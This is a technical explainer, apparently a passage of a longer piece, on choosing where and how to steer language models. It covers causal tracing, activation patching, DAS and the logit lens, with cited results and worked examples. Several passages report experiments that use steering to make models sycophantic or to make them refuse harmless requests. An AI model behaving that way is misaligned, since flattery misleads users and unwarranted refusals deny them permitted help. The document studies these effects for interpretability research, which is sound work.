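# Finding steering directions by causal tracing, logit lens and direct logit attribution

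## Steering directions and the parts of a language model they act on

A steering direction is a vector that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations as it runs, to change what it writes. The model's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only as long as the researcher keeps adding the vector. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) told a chat model that people should eat nothing but dessert and asked for its opinion. The model enthusiastically agreed when they added a direction for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of merit), and gave a short lecture on sugar and calories when they subtracted it.

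To steer a language model, a researcher has to choose a vector and a place in the model to add it. Researchers usually choose the place by trying many and comparing the results. Causal tracing, the logit lens and direct logit attribution are methods of examining a model's internals that might narrow this search. All three depend on how the model builds up its output.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models use a design called the decoder-only transformer, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in full.

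The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. Each token position then has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer this way and compares the stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. The value of the stream at one layer and one position is a hidden state, written h. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

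Each layer contains an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer. The attention sublayer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, collects information from the hidden states there in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. This is how information moves between tokens. The MLP (a small feed-forward network) handles each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. "Component" means a head, a whole attention sublayer or an MLP sublayer.

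A normalisation step before each sublayer rescales its input to a standard size, so components respond much more to the direction of a hidden state than to its length. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

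Since components only ever add to the stream, the last hidden state at a position is a plain sum:

h_last = embedding + (sum of all head outputs) + (sum of all MLP outputs)

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so its final residual stream is the sum of 1,024 head outputs, 32 MLP outputs and the embedding. Ferrando and colleagues show that the logits are also a sum, with one contribution from each component, if we treat the scaling factor in the final normalisation as a constant. This is because matrix multiplication distributes over addition.

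The sum is exact for a finished run, but it cannot be used to predict the effect of a change made partway through. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* illustrates this with an additive edit. Adding a vector v to the stream at some layer does not simply add v to the last hidden state. Every later component receives a different input, and because the MLPs and the normalisation are nonlinear, its output changes in ways that cannot be predicted from the sum. The note concludes that the architecture alone gives no reason to expect steering to work, so evidence that it does must come from experiments.

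### Measuring what the model prefers

To say that steering worked, one needs a number for the behaviour. The simplest applies when the behaviour comes down to a choice between two tokens, such as the answer letters A and B. It is the logit difference, the logit of A minus the logit of B. Softmax divides both exponentiated scores by the same total, and that total cancels on subtraction, so the logit difference equals the difference in log-probability. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this identity and its geometric reading. If w_A and w_B are the vectors in W_U belonging to the two tokens, then

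logit difference = (w_A − w_B) · h_last

after normalisation. A preference between two answers is thus a projection of the last hidden state onto a single direction. It also converts easily to a probability between the two options: a logit difference of 0 means 50% for A, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

Many behaviours cannot be measured from a single token. Sycophancy, for example, may only become clear after several sentences, so researchers let the model write and have a classifier or a second language model grade the text. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, uses a judge that gives each text 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and takes the harmonic mean of the three scores. A steered model that repeats the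 target word endlessly scores zero on fluency and so zero overall.

Two-option scores and grades of free-form answers do not always agree. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used two-option scoring to choose steering settings for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then had a judge grade free-form answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which had been steered. For sycophancy, the grade rose as expected, from 1.35 with the direction subtracted to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the direction added. But for hallucination, either adding or subtracting the direction raised the grade from 1.86 to about 2.08.

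In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B with a sycophancy direction on arithmetic questions, and the judged sycophancy of its replies rose from around 1 to 9.42 out of 10. Some of that 9.42 may reflect damaged text, because the judged coherence of the replies also fell to 4.17. But when they applied the same direction at the same strength while the model processed a finished transcript, and asked it whether the assistant there was being sycophantic, its YES/NO preference shifted towards NO. A method that predicts changes in next-token scores may therefore be a poor guide to the replies a user would read.

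### Building a direction and adding it

The most common recipe for a direction is the difference of means. Collect examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not, run the model on both, record the hidden states at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

d = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

Panickssery and colleagues used two-option multiple-choice questions. They presented each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter, and recorded activations at the letter. Everything before the letter is identical within a pair, so it cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. Averaging these differences over hundreds of pairs then removes much of what is specific to any one question.

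Steering replaces the hidden state h with h + αd at the chosen layer:

h ← h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour.

Suppose a model's hidden states have only two numbers. Two examples with the behaviour give (5, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (4, 2), and two without it give (2, 2) and (0, 4), with mean (1, 3). The steering direction is then d = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). If a new prompt has hidden state (1, 3), steering with α = 0.5 moves it to (2.5, 2.5), and α = 1 moves it to (4, 2), the average state of the examples with the behaviour. Suppose also that this is the last layer, that normalisation can be ignored, and that w_A − w_B = (1, −1), where A is the answer showing the behaviour. The logit difference is 1 − 3 = −2 without steering, 0 at half strength and 2 at full strength. Between the two options, the probability of A rises from 12% to 50%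 to 88%. This calculation would not be possible at an earlier layer, because all the later components would act on the edited state first.

The direction d can also come from a probe, a classifier trained to detect the behaviour from hidden states. In AxBench, difference of means and a linear probe detected concepts about equally well (0.942 and 0.940, where 1 is perfect), but difference of means steered better, with an overall score of 0.239 out of 2 against 0.098. Both steered much less well than an instruction in the prompt, which scored 0.894.

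### How large a push, and compared with what

Interpreting a value of α requires knowing the length of the hidden state. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average lengths at the steered layer of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A vector of length 10 would be about 29% as long as the average Llama state but only about 0.6% as long as the average Qwen state. Hidden states also get longer with depth within the same model.

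For this reason, many researchers first scale d to length 1, written d̂, and then set its size as a fraction c of the hidden state's length: h ← h + c‖h‖d̂. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this so that a given strength has the same meaning at every layer and in every model. Skipping this step can produce false findings. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models of different sizes with the same raw coefficient, and steering seemed to work better in larger models. But the coefficient ranged from 12% to 27% of the hidden state's length, depending on the model. When they scaled the strength to that length, the trend was no longer significant, and within each model the effect rose with strength, peaked, and then fell as the output degraded.

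*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with the contrast between frightening and neutral scenes, keeps d at its natural length instead of scaling it to the hidden state, so α = 1 means one observed gap between the two classes. Hidden states there had lengths of 244 to 391, and the directions only 33 to 59. Scaling to the hidden state would have made one unit of strength about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, which would probably have garbled the text. However, *VERS* (2026) steers a small reasoning model with a vector as long as the hidden state, though only at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning. Whether steering garbles the text seems to depend on how often the vector is added as well as on the vector's length.

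Any sufficiently large disturbance will change a model's output, so a steering result also needs a control, and the standard one is a random direction of the same length. In the two-number example, (2.24, 2.24) is as long as d but does not change the logit difference. Raj made this comparison at 109 steering settings, with 20 random directions for each. On average, the steering directions shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.124 and the random ones by 0.001.

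Passing this test is necessary but fairly easy, because in thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, point out that vectors of equal length need not disturb a model equally, so they matched their controls by how much each changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Their direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B had an effect of 4.23 on a logit scale, larger than that of any of 320 random directions. They then rebuilt the direction from the same example pairs after swapping the two members of randomly chosen pairs. Four of 320 such vectors had a larger effect than the original, and all four pointed in much the same direction. The random control therefore rules out mere disturbance as the explanation for the effect, but leaves open whether d is the only or the best direction for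 the behaviour.

### Trying every layer

The remaining choice is the layer, and the reference test for it is the layer sweep, which means steering at each layer in turn and measuring the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues made the sweep a standard part of steering with their 2023 method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds difference-of-means vectors at all positions after the user's prompt. They built vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, and tried each at every layer with α = −1 and α = 1 on 50 held-out questions. The effect peaked around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version.

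They also added the layer 13 vector at other layers. It still worked, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The layer a direction is taken from and the layer it is added to are therefore separate choices. They acknowledged that using a single multiplier throughout the sweep was a weakness. Different layers may need different strengths, so a layer could look poor only because the multiplier was wrong for it.

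Later sweeps found that the best layer for steering varies between models. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports layer 15 as best for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and layer 29 of 80 for the 70-billion-parameter one, which is proportionally earlier. Raj found the best layers between 11 and 16 in two Llama models and a Mistral model, but between 17 and 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that practitioners still choose the layer by trial and error, usually starting with the middle one as a default.

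Sweeping over layers and strengths is practical for multiple-choice questions on a small model. The sweep on Llama 2 7B took 32 layers × 2 strengths × 50 questions, or 3,200 short runs per behaviour, and computing a vector took under five minutes on one GPU. Raj searched more carefully, scanning all layers at two strengths and then trying nine strengths at each of nine layers around the best one. This search covers 119 distinct settings on a 32-layer model, which takes roughly 36,000 runs with 300 sycophancy questions.

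Testing steering on generated text takes too much computation to repeat at every place in a model. For each concept and layer, AxBench generated 140 answers (10 instructions at 14 strengths) of up to 128 tokens, each graded by a judge, and it tested only two layers per model. Covering all 26 layers of its smaller model would take 3,640 answers per concept, and it has 500 concepts. Steering the output of individual heads instead of whole layers would further multiply the number of places to test.

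Avoiding this work requires another way to choose which layer to steer and which direction to add there. The layer where a probe detects the behaviour best is not always the best layer to steer. Bajwa and Poesio detected high-stakes situations best at layer 20, but steered best at layers 6 to 10.

Causal tracing copies activations from one run of the model into another (activation patching) and measures how much the output changes when each layer, position or component is patched. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an earlier hidden state, or to a steering direction, to show which tokens it favours. Direct logit attribution splits the sum of component outputs to measure how much each component contributes to a logit or a logit difference.

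## How causal tracing locates a layer and a direction

Causal tracing tests where to steer a model by copying the hidden state at one layer and position from one run into another. If this changes the answer, the answer depends on something in that state, and adding a vector there might change the answer too.

### The original three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the name "causal tracing" in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves facts. They took prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", and ran the model on each one in three ways.

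- In the clean run, they processed the prompt normally and recorded every hidden state.
- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so that the model could no longer tell what the sentence was about. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves.
- In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back the clean hidden state at one layer and one position, then let the rest of the model compute as usual.

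The total effect is the drop in the probability of "Seattle" from the clean run to the corrupted run. The indirect effect of the restored state is the rise in that probability from the corrupted run to the restored run.

Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which was expected because the model computes its answer from them, but the effect at the subject token was a new finding. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only up to 1.6.

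To test whether the MLPs mattered, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state while holding the later MLPs at that position to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact at the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same noise method, with its three runs, to models that fill in masked tokens.

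### The general procedure

Most researchers now use a second prompt instead of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Take the first as the clean prompt and the second as the corrupted one, and let LD be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt, overwrites one activation with its value from the Colosseum prompt, and computes

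recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change LD, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and patching the MLP output at layer 10 raises it to 1. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. If patching an attention head instead lowers LD to −2.6, the recovery is −0.1, so the head's clean output reduces the preference for the right answer. Recoveries need not add up to 1, because later activations include the effects of earlier ones.

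Repeating the patch at every layer, position or component gives a map of where patching changes the output. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole hidden states, then moving on to single heads and MLPs. Path patching, a still finer variant, lets the patched activation reach only one chosen later component.

The map shows only what differs between the two prompts. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model represents the language of the sentence, while patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" would locate where it selects which attribute to recall. Components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as one that promotes place names in general, don't appear. For steering, the two prompts should therefore differ in the behaviour to be steered and in as little else as possible, like the example pairs used to compute a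 difference of means.

The patch must also cover only some of a layer's positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if the two prompts have the same length, patching all positions of any one layer gives a recovery of exactly 1, because everything after that layer is then identical to the clean run. A map made by patching whole layers would therefore show 1 at every layer. A map made by patching the last position alone must also reach exactly 1 by the final layer, whatever the behaviour. A trace can therefore distinguish layers only by patching a few positions, whereas steering methods often add their vector at many positions at once.

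### Restoring and disrupting

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. A researcher can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether the clean activations are necessary for it.

These two tests can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that reads from two others, A and B. If C needs both inputs, restoring A alone doesn't recover the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but disrupting either one breaks it. If C needs only one of them, restoring either recovers the behaviour, and disrupting either has no effect, because the other is enough.

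Their second example is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Disruption finds the head, the neuron and both words. Restoration finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps.

Restoration resembles steering more closely, since both try to produce a behaviour in a run that lacks it. But it cannot show that a site is the only one that works. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful patch identifies a sufficient "control handle", and that other components may work equally well. Someone who only wants to steer can accept this, as long as they don't assume that the site with the largest restoration effect is the only good place to add a vector.

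### How the map depends on the experimenter's choices

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) revisited factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts and varied the details of the method. When they added noise to the subject, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped the subject for a similar one instead, the peak was barely visible, and the peak under noise was two to five times as high. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the more concentrated map.

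Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any it saw in training, which disrupts its normal computation as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from the smallest GPT-2 model and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". A few heads, called name movers, attend to the correct name, and they put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attend to "John" in the same way. With noise on the second "John" instead, they put 0.26 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that guide the name movers. This fully recovered the logit difference after the swap (1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

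The measure of output also changes the map. For GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda added up the patching effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token matters much more than the middle ones when measured by probability, but only slightly more when measured by logit difference, and with noise the logit difference shows the middle tokens mattering more. Part of the reason may be that the same change in logit difference can produce very different changes in probability. Between two options, raising the logit difference from −5 to −4 moves the probability from 0.7% to 1.8%, while raising it from 0 to 1 moves it from 50% to 73%. Probability therefore gives more weight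 to patches that bring the model close to changing its answer. It can also hide components that push against the right answer, because a probability already near zero has no room to fall. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed one of two known heads of this kind in the smallest GPT-2 model when they used probability, but found it when they used logit difference.

A third choice is how many layers to patch at once. To map the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint patch gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum, and the peak for single layers was fairly weak. Layers in a window may together produce an effect that none produces alone, and patching them together also keeps corrupted information from re-entering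 between them. A peak from a ten-layer window is therefore weak evidence for steering at its central layer.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in a different prompt instead of adding noise, measuring the effect with the logit difference, and testing single layers before windows of layers. Heimersheim and Nanda add that noise has fallen out of favour, partly because slightly weaker noise can fail to disrupt the answer. The same advice probably applies to tracing a behaviour such as sycophancy, though these experiments cover only facts, names and other short completions.

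### Attribution patching

Each patch needs its own run of the model. Patching every attention head in Llama 3.1 8B takes 1,024 runs per pair of prompts, and patching each at 20 separate positions takes 20,480. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a much cheaper approximation based on gradients:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∂LD/∂a

Here a is an activation, and the gradient ∂LD/∂a, taken in the corrupted run, is the rate at which LD changes with each number in a. If the two runs differ by (0.5, −0.2) at some head and the gradient there is (4, 5), the estimated effect is 2 − 1 = 1. In the earlier example, that would raise LD from −2 to −1, a recovery of about 0.17. One backward pass gives the gradients for all activations, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every patch.

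The estimate treats the model as linear between the two runs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes it as a first-order Taylor expansion whose error comes mainly from curvature. For example, when an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to its input hardly alter the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even though a full patch might move the attention to a different token. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as a cause of false negatives, where the estimate misses an important component, and fixes it by recomputing the attention weights exactly.

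*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that attribution patching's estimates can differ from true patching effects, so the method works best for drawing up a shortlist. *AtP* proposes estimating every effect, patching the top candidates exactly, and then patching random groups of the remaining components to check whether the estimates missed anything large.

### From a site to a direction

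Causal tracing shows where to intervene, but steering also needs a vector to add there. Replacing a hidden state h with h′ is the same as adding h′ − h, so each patch is already a kind of steering. But the vector h′ − h comes from one pair of prompts and contains everything that differs between them. Averaging it over many pairs gives the difference of means. The simplest procedure is therefore to run the trace and then compute a difference of means at the best site.

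Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, applied this procedure to models that answer questions about images. Their clean image showed two objects, for instance one to the left of the other, and the corrupted image showed them with their positions swapped. They patched each head separately and ranked the heads by recovery. Heads that score well alone may not work as a group, so they also tested the top-ranked heads together, first by replacing those heads' outputs with their averages, and then by doing the same to all the other heads. About 1% of the heads in the language part of each model were enough to drive the answers.

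At these heads they took the difference of means between opposite answers, scaled it to length 1, and called it v. They did not add v directly, since that would push every answer the same way. They used

h ← h + α((h − μ) · v)v

where h is now the head's output and μ is its average. This exaggerates whichever way the head already leans. Accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points on average in InternVL3.5, 6.5 in Ministral3 and 7.9 in Gemma3, without harming general question answering.

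The other approach is to learn the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) patches only the part of a hidden state that lies along a unit vector u:

h ← h + (u · (h′ − h))u

Training adjusts u until this partial patch changes the model's output to what it would have been on the other prompt. When DAS trains more than one vector, it learns a subspace instead of a single direction.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, used both tracing and DAS to study how models guess what a drug does from the ending of its name. For example, a model may describe a fictitious drug called "dimicillin" as an antibiotic. They traced this in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, by patching activations from names with a real ending into names with a meaningless one. The patches had large effects at the last token of the drug's name in layers 2 to 10, and at the final token of the prompt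 in later layers.

They then trained one DAS direction at each layer, at the last token of the name. Patching worked best around layers 7 to 10, where a single direction changed the model's top answer in 45% of cases. The results dropped sharply after layer 17. They steered with the directions from layers 8 and 10 on 150 fictitious names held out from training. At a strength of 5, the layer 8 direction made the model reject 84% of the names it had confidently treated as drugs. Reversing the sign made it accept 76% of the names it had confidently rejected. Layer 10 gave similar results.

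Mo and colleagues tested two controls, a random direction at layer 8 and a DAS direction from layer 23, and both had almost no effect. A difference of means at layer 8 flipped 30% of answers, while the learned direction flipped 76%. Tracing and steering thus agreed on the early-middle layers. But they steered at only a few layers, and they had learned the layer 23 direction at the drug's name. The traces suggest that by layer 23 the information has moved to the end of the prompt, so a direction learned there might have worked.

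### When a learned direction creates its own effect

DAS is trained to change the output, so it may find a direction that does so in a way the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Suppose one direction differs between the two prompts, but nothing later in the model reads it. They call this direction disconnected. Suppose that later components would respond to a second direction, but it has the same value on both prompts. They call this one dormant. Patching along either has no effect, yet patching along a mixture of the two can change the output:

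v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in which the hidden state has two numbers. The hidden states of the two runs differ by (1, 0), and the output depends only on the second number. Patching the whole state changes only the first number, so the output doesn't change. Patching only along u = (1, 1)/√2 adds (0.5, 0.5), because the difference has a component of 1/√2 along u. This raises the output by 0.5 by changing the second number, which was the same in both runs.

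Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this illusion in the name task described above. Patching a learned direction in one MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP did not lower it at all. They argue that the illusion is especially likely in MLP activations, because the MLP's second matrix maps many directions to zero, and less likely in the residual stream. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful.

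Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patching along the direction DAS learned with patching the whole state at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, across 78 tasks and six models of up to about a billion parameters. The DAS direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them, even though the whole state contains everything along that direction. In one movie review, patching the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of a small Qwen model moved the answer by 9% of the total effect, and patching along the DAS direction moved it by 86%. When they held the later attention weights fixed, the DAS effect fell to 9%, so most of it came from a change in what later positions attended to.

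They trace the excess to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which continues to reward larger effects. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole-state patch instead, most of the excess disappeared. A difference of means, which isn't trained on the output, also stayed close to the whole-state effect outside the name task, at 88% of it in total. The difference of means is therefore a weaker tool in some cases, as in the drug-name experiment, but a more faithful indicator of how much the model itself uses a site.

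Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for researchers who report a learned effect. First, researchers should measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, alone and together with one other region of the layer, and use the larger result as a reference. Second, they should report the ratio of the learned effect to this reference and attribute any excess to the training objective. Third, if the reference is not above zero, they should not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend repeating the measurement with attention held fixed. The whole procedure takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts. In the drug-name study, whole-state patching peaked at layers 6 to 8, so the site passes the third step, but the size of the learned effect may be partly due to the training objective. An inflated direction can still be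 useful for steering, which needs only a reliable change in output, but it is risky to choose a layer because DAS scored highly there.

### Choosing heads for long answers

A trace usually measures the preference between two next tokens, which suits facts better than a style or an attitude that runs through a whole reply. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extended the method to whole replies. For each task they wrote 50 pairs of prompts, such as the same question with an instruction to respond in prose or in verse, and recorded the model's reply to each. They then ran the prose prompt with one attention head's output copied from the verse prompt, and scored the head by

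log P(verse reply) − log P(prose reply)

with both probabilities taken in the patched run. The model only has to assign probabilities to two existing replies, so the search needs no new text and no judge. They ranked all heads by this score and steered the highest-ranked ones.

Besides verse, they tried to make models refuse harmless requests and, to test whether they could reduce sycophancy, criticise work that the user claimed to love. They used three models of 10.7 to 14 billion parameters and compared five ways of choosing heads. Three were versions of their method: activation patching, attribution patching, and "knockouts", which set a head's output to zero. The other two were linear probes and random choice. For each, they tested 12 fractions of heads, from 1% to 100%, and 10 steering strengths. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the concept, relevance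 and fluency.

They also tried three ways of steering the chosen heads: adding a difference of means, overwriting the head's output with a scaled average, and a trained edit called ReFT. Averaged over models, tasks, fractions and strengths, their success rates were:

| Heads chosen by | Difference of means | Overwriting | ReFT | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
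| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Knockouts | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Choosing heads by patching helped most for steering with the difference of means, and the gradient estimate, which takes less compute, worked as well as exact patching. For the other two ways of steering, patching was only slightly better than probes, and probes did much better in two of the three models when overwriting was used to induce verse. Choosing heads by knockout did no better overall than choosing them at random, which suggests that the heads required for a behaviour are often not the best ones for inducing it.

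These averages include many poor settings, so they mostly show how well each choice of heads works when the settings are poor. With good settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in every task and model except refusal in SOLAR. But selecting heads was not always necessary. In the Qwen model, adding the difference of means to every head at a strength of 1 induced refusal in 94% of replies, and no smaller set of heads did better. For sycophancy in the same model, steering a random 3% of the heads could reach 100% success.

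The researchers had also used the same prompts to choose the heads, build the vectors and measure success. On new datasets, the best settings succeeded 40–80% of the time for refusal, 20–80% for verse and 10–30% for sycophancy.

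## How the logit lens reads a layer or a direction as words

Causal tracing finds hidden states that affect an answer, but it does not show what they contain. The logit lens gives a rough idea by turning a vector from inside the model into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. It applies the model's last step early:

logit lens(h) = W_U N(h)

Here h is a hidden state from any layer and N is the final normalisation. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens treats everything the later components would add to h as zero.

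Researchers apply the lens to hidden states to see at which layer an answer appears, and to steering directions to see which words each one favours.

### Reading a hidden state

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, N scales every state to length 5, and the vocabulary has three tokens. The tokens' vectors in W_U are (1, 0) for "the", (0.5, 0.5) for "London" and (0, 1) for "Paris". The model is completing a sentence about the capital of France.

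At layer 10 the hidden state is (8, 6), which N scales to (4, 3). The logits are 4 for "the", 3.5 for "London" and 3 for "Paris", so "Paris" comes third, with a probability of 19%. At layer 20 the state is (9, 12), which N scales to (3, 4). The logits are now 3, 3.5 and 4, and "Paris" comes first with 51%. Repeating this at every layer shows where the answer rises in rank.

The explainer *J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers gave bland continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The model may have identified the animal earlier, in a form that the logit lens cannot decode, so layer 26 is not necessarily the place to change it. A different lens, described below, found "spiders" in the same model at layer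 21.

### Reading a steering direction

For a steering direction d, researchers usually compute W_U d without the normalisation, because the normalisation's scaling factor depends on the hidden state that d is added to. For example, d = (3, −1) gives 3 for "the", 1 for "London" and −1 for "Paris", so it favours "the" and disfavours "Paris".

Suppose layer 20 is the last layer. Adding d to its state gives (12, 11), which N scales to about (3.69, 3.38). The logit of "the" minus the logit of "Paris" rises from −1 to 0.31. The list gave a difference of 4 between the two tokens, and N had divided the original state by 3, so we would expect a rise of 4/3, or about 1.33. The actual rise is 1.31, so the list is a good guide at the last layer. At an earlier layer, it shows only what the direction would promote if no later layer acted.

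Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, read several steering vectors this way. They were studying why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise far beyond their training examples, such as when a model trained to pick the risky option in made-up scenarios then describes itself as a risk-taker. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B by training a small set of extra weights in a single MLP. These weights added almost the same direction to the model's activations at every token, whatever the text, so averaging what they added gave a steering vector.

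For a model trained to choose safely, the layer 22 vector's top ten tokens included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce". They also included "clarinet", whose score of 0.07 was just below the top score of 0.08. Wang and colleagues checked the top ten tokens of the risky and safe vectors at layers 20 to 29 and found related words at many of these layers.

The vectors for their other tasks were unreadable. In one task, the model learned an unnamed city's distances to other cities and then had to name the city. In another, it learned the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2, and then had to describe the function. At early layers, the vectors for the function task could still make the model describe the function, though less reliably than fine-tuning did. Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly. For risky and safe behaviour,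 these were less readable than the averaged vectors but steered at least as well as fine-tuning.

A direction with an unreadable list may therefore still be useful or meaningful. The list shows that the direction does not directly favour words related to the behaviour, so if it works, it probably works through later components. The layer may also make the list unreadable, because the lens is less reliable at early layers. Fine-tuning worked best at layer 22 for risky and safe behaviour, but at layer 15 for the city Tokyo and layer 2 for the function 3x + 2. Some concepts, such as "multiply by three and add two", also have no single token that could appear in the list.

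A readable list is a useful check that the vector is related to the intended concept. But a vector that favours the word "cautious" may lead the model to write about caution without acting cautiously.

### Why early layers are hard to read

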